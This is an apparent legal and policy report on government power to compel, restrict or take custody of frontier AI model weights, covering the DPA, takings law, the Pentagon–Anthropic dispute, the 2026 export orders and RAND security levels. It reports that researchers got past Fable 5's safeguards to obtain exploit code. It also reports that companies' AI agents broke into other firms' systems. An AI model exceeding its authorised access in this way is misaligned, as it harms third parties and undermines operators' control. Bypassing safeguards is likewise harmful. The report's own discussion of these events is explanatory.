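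Under the same section of the act, the president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company able to carry it out, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. They have rarely used it since, so courts have said little about its limits. The act itself excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to make researchers stay in their jobs. It also requires the president, before controlling the general civilian supply of a material, to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. A plan to reserve most AI chips for a state project would have to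 meet that test.

The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. A 2023 executive order relied on this power to make developers report their large training runs, their safety tests, who possessed the weights, and how they protected them. It did not require developers to hand over the weights themselves.

A company that willfully disobeys a priority or allocation order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

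The powers in the Defense Production Act are temporary, and Congress has repeatedly extended them. In September, Phillips reported that they would expire in December (*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, 2026). In late October, the administration was still using the act to pay for more fuel production, according to CBS News (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). At the start of December, it was unclear whether Congress would extend the act again. Grabow objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for economic intervention (*The Defense Production Act*, 2026).

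The president would still have some powers if the act lapsed. It also expired in October 1990, and during the Gulf War the first President Bush relied on older laws to give military orders priority.

### From contract terms to the file itself

In February, the Pentagon demanded the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that this is an existing product on new terms, since the weights and abilities would stay the same, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Federal regulations normally let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, though the breadth of the allocation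 power arguably favors the government.

An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. A model without its trained refusals looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly let the president demand one. The government could argue that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology, but federal regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. That case involved a much weaker law, so the government would have a stronger case under the act, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something it opposes.

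Rozenshtein does not consider a third demand, for the weights themselves. By the same reasoning, whether the government could compel a developer to hand them over would depend partly on what the developer already supplies. OpenAI has licensed its weights to Microsoft, so the government could argue that it was asking for something OpenAI already provides to a customer. The act's definition of materials also covers products and the technical information needed to use them. A developer that had never let a customer hold its weights could more plausibly argue that they were a new product.

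Even against OpenAI, the argument would support a licensed copy better than a transfer of control. Officials allocate copper because a ton that goes to a shell factory cannot also go to a car factory. Weights can be copied, so an order to delete the developer's own copies would have little to do with allocation. The information power is no better a basis for taking control, because it exists to help officials administer the act. It lets them inspect a company's property but not use it to run the business.

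Courts have another reason to read the act narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect clear authority from Congress before accepting that an old or vague law gives the executive a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress wrote the DPA so that presidents could direct industry. It could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who argued in 2025 that the doctrine should not normally apply to national security. This answer is strong for priority orders but weak for taking the weights, because Congress once included a power to requisition property in the act and then let it expire.

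### Seizure without Congress

A president might try to take the weights without relying on any statute. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills this way in April 1952, when a strike threatened production during the Korean War. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the order needed a basis in a statute or the Constitution and had neither.

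Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to the limits of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's wishes. Five years before Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. A president who seized weights today would face a similar problem because the seizure power in the Defense Production Act has lapsed.

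Two older laws still allow some seizures. Under the Military Selective Service Act, the president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the government can take over its plant and run it to fill the order, but must pay fair compensation. A similar law applies when the country is at war or war is imminent. No court has decided whether a data center is a plant for this purpose or a model is an article. A model built for the military would fit the selective service law better than a general commercial one. Even then, the law would let officials run the facility to fill an order, but not keep the technology permanently.

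How quickly a court acted would also matter more than it did in 1952. The judges could give back the steel mills because the mills were still there and had not been duplicated, but a court could not so easily undo the copying of weights.

### What the state would have to pay

With a valid statute, the government could take the weights, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. A pesticide maker had objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of test data the company had submitted. The Court held that the agency might have to pay if it used or disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. The company had a much weaker claim to compensation for data it submitted after Congress changed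 the rules, because it then knew what the agency might do with them.

Weights that a developer keeps secret would probably qualify as a trade secret. But *Monsanto* suggests that Congress could obtain them without paying compensation by requiring developers to deposit their weights as a condition of selling a powerful model, since those who applied would know the terms. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Supreme Court refused to let the government take part of farmers' raisin crops without payment as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because that case involved pesticides, which are dangerous. A model that can help design a pathogen is also dangerous, but *Monsanto* concerned data about a product, whereas the weights are the product itself. The government could therefore more easily defend a deposit requirement that let officials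 use the weights only for safety testing than one that let them use the model for other purposes.

Compensation depends on the owner's loss, not on the government's gain. As a rough formula,

*payment* = *V*₀ − *V*₁,

where *V*₀ is the market value of the developer's property before the taking and *V*₁ its value afterwards. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to its developer (an invented figure), including $1 billion from expected government sales. If the state takes a copy and uses it only in its own agencies, the developer loses about $1 billion. If the state gives copies to competitors and the model's value falls to $8 billion, the loss is $12 billion. Exclusive custody would cost the full $20 billion, plus any damage to the rest of the business. Taking a copy could thus be quite cheap, even if the model were worth far more than that to the military.

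The government might owe no compensation for ordering a developer to stop or delete a model. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to gold mines that the government had closed during World War II to free workers and equipment for other mines. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up to keep them from the Japanese. Both cases arose in wartime, and a developer would have a better claim if officials destroyed a model in peacetime on weak evidence. But in both, the government kept others from using the property without using it itself. That distinction would give a government with a tight budget some reason to prefer pausing a model to taking it over.

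### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment could limit some of these orders, but courts have not decided how it applies to weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. Another court held a year later that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Weights are harder to classify because nobody can read them as an argument, yet a developer chooses the examples and feedback that shape how its model answers.

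In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some of the choices websites make about what to display are protected expression, but several justices doubted that this would extend to all automated decisions. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The free speech argument is strongest against forced retraining, which would make a developer produce a model that expressed values the developer rejects. It is also fairly strong against a ban on publishing weights, since American courts are very suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. It would do much less to prevent a forced handover of the weights, because Anthropic would not have to express anything if the government retrained its own copy and did not call it Claude.

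### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The legal fight of 2026 involved a different kind of pressure. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records his two threats. The Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Labeling the company a supply-chain risk treated it as a danger to national security, while using the DPA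 treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

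Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, and the dispute over each went to a different court. One, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, does not require an adversary.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans on 26 March. But on 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

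In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. The evidence of a security threat was weak. On 2 March Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote a memo describing Anthropic as hostile, but two days later he emailed the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

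Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers under *Youngstown*. Lin found that the company had not shown that a president lacks authority to tell agencies what to stop using. *Youngstown* therefore protects a company much better against seizure than against the loss of government business.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, thought Lin had gone too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that judges should review national security claims but argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

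The Washington court largely agreed on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority read the 2018 act to cover any supplier that manipulates a product to deny some of its functions, and said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found no free-speech violation because it concluded that the Pentagon had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions.

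Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and that honestly enforcing a contract did not qualify. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection on behalf of technology companies, some of which sell to the government.

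On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Lin's judgment against the other designation also stood, although Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, had expected the government to appeal.

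Throughout the dispute, the Pentagon had something close to custody of a model. Lin found that once Anthropic supplied Claude for military systems, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract. But the military also wanted later versions, and the Washington court accepted that the military could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". A government that seized the weights would likewise need the developer's cooperation to get a better model.

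The September ruling also lets the government press for that cooperation without the DPA, by threatening a company with exclusion. Exclusion does not force a company to provide anything, and a developer with few military customers could accept it. But for a developer that depends on defense contractors, the threat could be almost as effective as a command.

### China, Britain and the European Union

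Chinese law gives the state more direct powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property during a national mobilisation. Owners are entitled to compensation but have little chance of getting a court to overturn a requisition.

Britain has no constitutional court that can strike down an act of Parliament, so a government with a majority can obtain new powers quickly. In April 2025 Parliament took one day to pass a law that let ministers direct steel companies and take control of the assets of any that disobeyed. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that confiscate property, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve those regulations within seven days, and they normally lapse after 30.

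The European Union mainly regulates access to its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. The power to nationalize belongs to the member states, but none of them can seize weights held only on American servers.

### Which transfers need a new American law

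| What the government wants | Existing power | Is a new statute necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a model already on sale | DPA priority order | No, while the DPA is in force |
| Reports on training, testing and security | DPA information power | No, for reports related to national defense |
| The same model without contract limits | DPA allocation power | Perhaps not, but a court would have to decide |
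| A model retrained against the developer's wishes | A weak argument under the DPA | Probably |
| A copy of the weights for government use | A contested argument under the DPA, best where the developer already licenses its weights | Probably |
| Exclusive custody, with deletion of other copies | None, apart from narrow and temporary powers over military plants | Yes |
| Compulsory escrow or deposit before release | None | Yes |
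| Compulsory licences for competitors | A court order in a competition case | Yes, for a general rule |
| Ownership of the company against its owners' wishes | None | Yes, with compensation |

The government needs no new compulsory power if the developer agrees. It can buy a licence, hire the developer as a contractor or accept a voluntary deposit of the weights, provided Congress has approved the money. Export-control law lets it restrict who receives a model, but not take the model for itself.

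Unless the developer consents, moving exclusive control to the state, an escrow agent or an international body therefore requires authorization from Congress. That could be a serious obstacle if officials learned of a transformative model only weeks before its developer planned to use it. Congress could reduce the risk by passing a limited law in advance, as it did before Wilson took over the railroads. The law would define what triggers the transfer, who holds the weights, what the developer is paid and when control ends.

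## How governments controlled frontier models in 2026 without taking them

In 2026 the US government decided who could use two companies' newest models, without a law of this kind and without taking any weights. It sent one company an export-control letter and made an informal request to the other. But a developer imposed the year's first major restriction on itself.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

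On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to offer the model to the general public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

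Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders repair, so Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. By 2 June they had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

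Supporters of private custody hope companies will use their power over releases this way. But Anthropic was also choosing which banks and software companies could fix their systems first. It discussed the model with US officials, who had no legal say in that choice.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials a way to take part in such choices. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models qualified.

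Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and officials would help choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order requires protection for the developer's intellectual property but does not specify whether access means using the model through an interface or holding a copy of the weights.

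One clause bars reading the section as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that developers would have little ability to challenge a finding that a model was covered, because the record was secret and the order defined no standard for coverage. That is tolerable if developers can ignore the scheme without consequences, but ten days later it became much less clear that they could.

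### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

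On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This is a private notice that imposes an export licence requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before publishing a general rule.

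This letter was far broader. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

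The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

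Mayer Brown, a law firm, found several weak points. In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, and the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting customers use software remotely, without giving them the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to the citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

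A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asks whether the department followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act, whether it tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access. Anthropic had no published criteria it could try to meet.

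### The bypass and the dispute over it

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered this a minor problem. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that no developer can prevent every bypass, and that holding every developer to that standard would stop nearly all new releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.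 More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

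Anthropic's test is fairly good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, although the company had an obvious interest in that result. The government has not published an evaluation to compare with it. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the same approach might unlock, which nobody could be sure of on the first evening. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning that the underlying model was dangerous, and one security researcher told the company, in effect, that it should expect a government to believe it if it keeps calling its product a weapon.

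Some observers suspected a different motive, because the Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. Commerce did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. But officials also restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which fits a general concern about hacking better than a grudge against one company.

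The order addressed neither worry well. A bypass of hacking safeguards is just as dangerous when used by an American criminal, whom an export rule does not cover. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were US citizens. If it had already checked their nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept selling the same model, with the same weakness, to any US citizen.

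### How the order ended

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the terms "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

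On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts at 18 days. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

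By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examined the safeguards before and after this change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown probably did little to improve safety.

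The government gained more in its relationship with Anthropic, which promised expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government research. Some of these promises extended work the company had been doing for nearly two years. Still, under the June executive order the government could only have invited Anthropic to make such promises, and the company made them while its best product was off the market.

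### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned a general launch. At the government's request, it instead offered the model to around 20 companies and gave officials their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a short-term step towards a wider release and argues that it should not become the normal procedure, because it keeps good tools from users and from people defending their own systems. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

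OpenAI was under no legal order, and it described its restrictions as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). No one can know what it would have done if Commerce had not shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. Kessler was fairly open about the connection in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

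The administration finished the framework for that route on 1 August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it to write a law on the same subject. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. In October Conner asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

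The test questions may need to stay secret, but an attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result.

### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

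The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories also agreed to work to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei called it "a start".

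It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December each company would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Missing any of these dates carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

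Good auditors could still find problems like those METR found in OpenAI's monitoring. But the accord gives officials no power over a release and doesn't transfer any of the powers that make up control of the weights. The government asked companies to hire auditors in response to actual break-ins, although it had earlier shut down a model in an evening over a bypass.

### China's draft export controls

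China took almost the opposite approach. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export approval, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

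Lutnick's order stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using a hosted model but would require developers to get approval before putting a restricted model on servers abroad. The draft is closer to ordinary export control because it regulates the movement of the technology itself. It would not stop a foreign criminal from misusing a model through its website.

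The Chinese rules also apply to a whole industry, and companies could read them before they took effect, which is an advantage over a private letter on a Friday evening. Officials would still decide each application and have many informal ways to influence a developer, so the rules don't make the Chinese state less powerful.

### Fast discretion or licensing without rules

The American restrictions differed mainly in what a developer risked by refusing.

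| Model | Form of the restriction | Who could use the model | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic's own decision | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | None, since nobody had ordered it |
| Fable 5, 12 to 30 June | Is-informed letter | No customers | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | The same letter, which Lutnick relaxed on 26 June | No customers, then certain trusted partners | Criminal and civil penalties |
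| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | A government request | About 20 companies | No legal penalty, but a possible export order |

Conner makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials set the standard, choose the early users and decide when general release may begin, all without authority from Congress. A president could use such a system to give one political party early access to a model, or to delay a company while letting through a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, but outsiders might never find out if it did, because the rules are secret.

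An appeal would also be difficult. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Even a company with a good case might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because its product would stay unavailable while the case was in court.

The argument for discretion starts from speed. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick acted, and a normal rule would have taken months. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, publishing the reasons might have helped attackers to find it. A temporary order is also far cheaper than a takeover. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, and 18 days of that is

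(18 / 365) × $47 billion ≈ $2.3 billion.

The company lost less than this, because its other models stayed on sale, though its customers had losses of their own. Suppose a needless pause costs $2.3 billion and a serious attack would cost $100 billion, which is an invented figure. By the same rule as for audits and takeovers, a pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack that it would prevent is above

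2.3 / (2.3 + 100) ≈ 2.2 percent.

Officials who acted at exactly that level would be justified each time, even though about 98 percent of their pauses would turn out to be needless. This is as good a reason to make them end pauses quickly as it is to let them start pauses quickly. The need for secrecy and haste was strongest on the first night. By the second week, Anthropic had tested the bypass on other models, and a judge with a security clearance could have compared its results with the government's.

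Conner accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and to give itself a way to overrule the decision. For example, an order could lapse after ten days unless a court had seen the evidence and extended it. Under that rule, Lutnick could have acted just as fast, but the government would have had to defend the order well before it withdrew it.

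Even with better rules, this kind of control is limited. Under the June order, Anthropic's American employees could legally have gone on using both models to build their successors, so the order offered little protection against dangers that begin inside the company. The order also could not have restricted Kimi K2.7. Commerce relied on Anthropic to shut off access, which worked because Anthropic was willing to obey and could end all public access from its own servers. Anthropic could not have done that if someone else had already had a copy of the weights.

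## Which custodian can keep the weights from being stolen

Export orders, release licences and agreements to pause bind only the lawful holder of the weights, so a thief can ignore them. Companies cannot yet keep out the most capable states and probably need government help to do so. This partly supports a common argument for state custody, that only a government can protect a transformative model from a rival government. But governments have also lost some of their own most valuable secrets.

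### RAND's five levels

The usual measure of weight security comes from a 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a developer can keep out. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
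|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
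| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. A leading state can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. The assurance is also weaker at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop its attackers, than at SL4, where it "can likely" stop them.

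RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It said some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. It also judged that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, which is a problem for any custodian that wants to sell access to the public.

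RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, changing the custodian would not prevent such an operation from stealing the weights.

The levels also reflect what attackers could do in 2024. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. Such a break-in is not a theft of weights, which should be behind further defences. But if AI gives three people skills that once took a large team, defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

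### What the companies have reached

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

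Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. This is a reasonable objection to the exact score, but it does little to answer the main criticism, because Anthropic itself, in its August risk report, treated sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as beyond its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could protect its models against them.

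*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, which covers theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programs. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against targeted theft by states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. Lisa Thiergart works at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit drafting a standard for that higher level. In a talk called *Security*, she personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

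The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but two models have leaked. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began sharing it with researchers, and in early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the customer had received early. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, among the most capable models of their time. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, which is a reason for caution about custody licences and full copies in escrow.

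The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states.

The potential harm from a theft has also grown. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to existing encryption. A state that stole a model able to make such discoveries might be able to repeat them and then read messages it had intercepted years earlier.

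### What it would take to reach SL5

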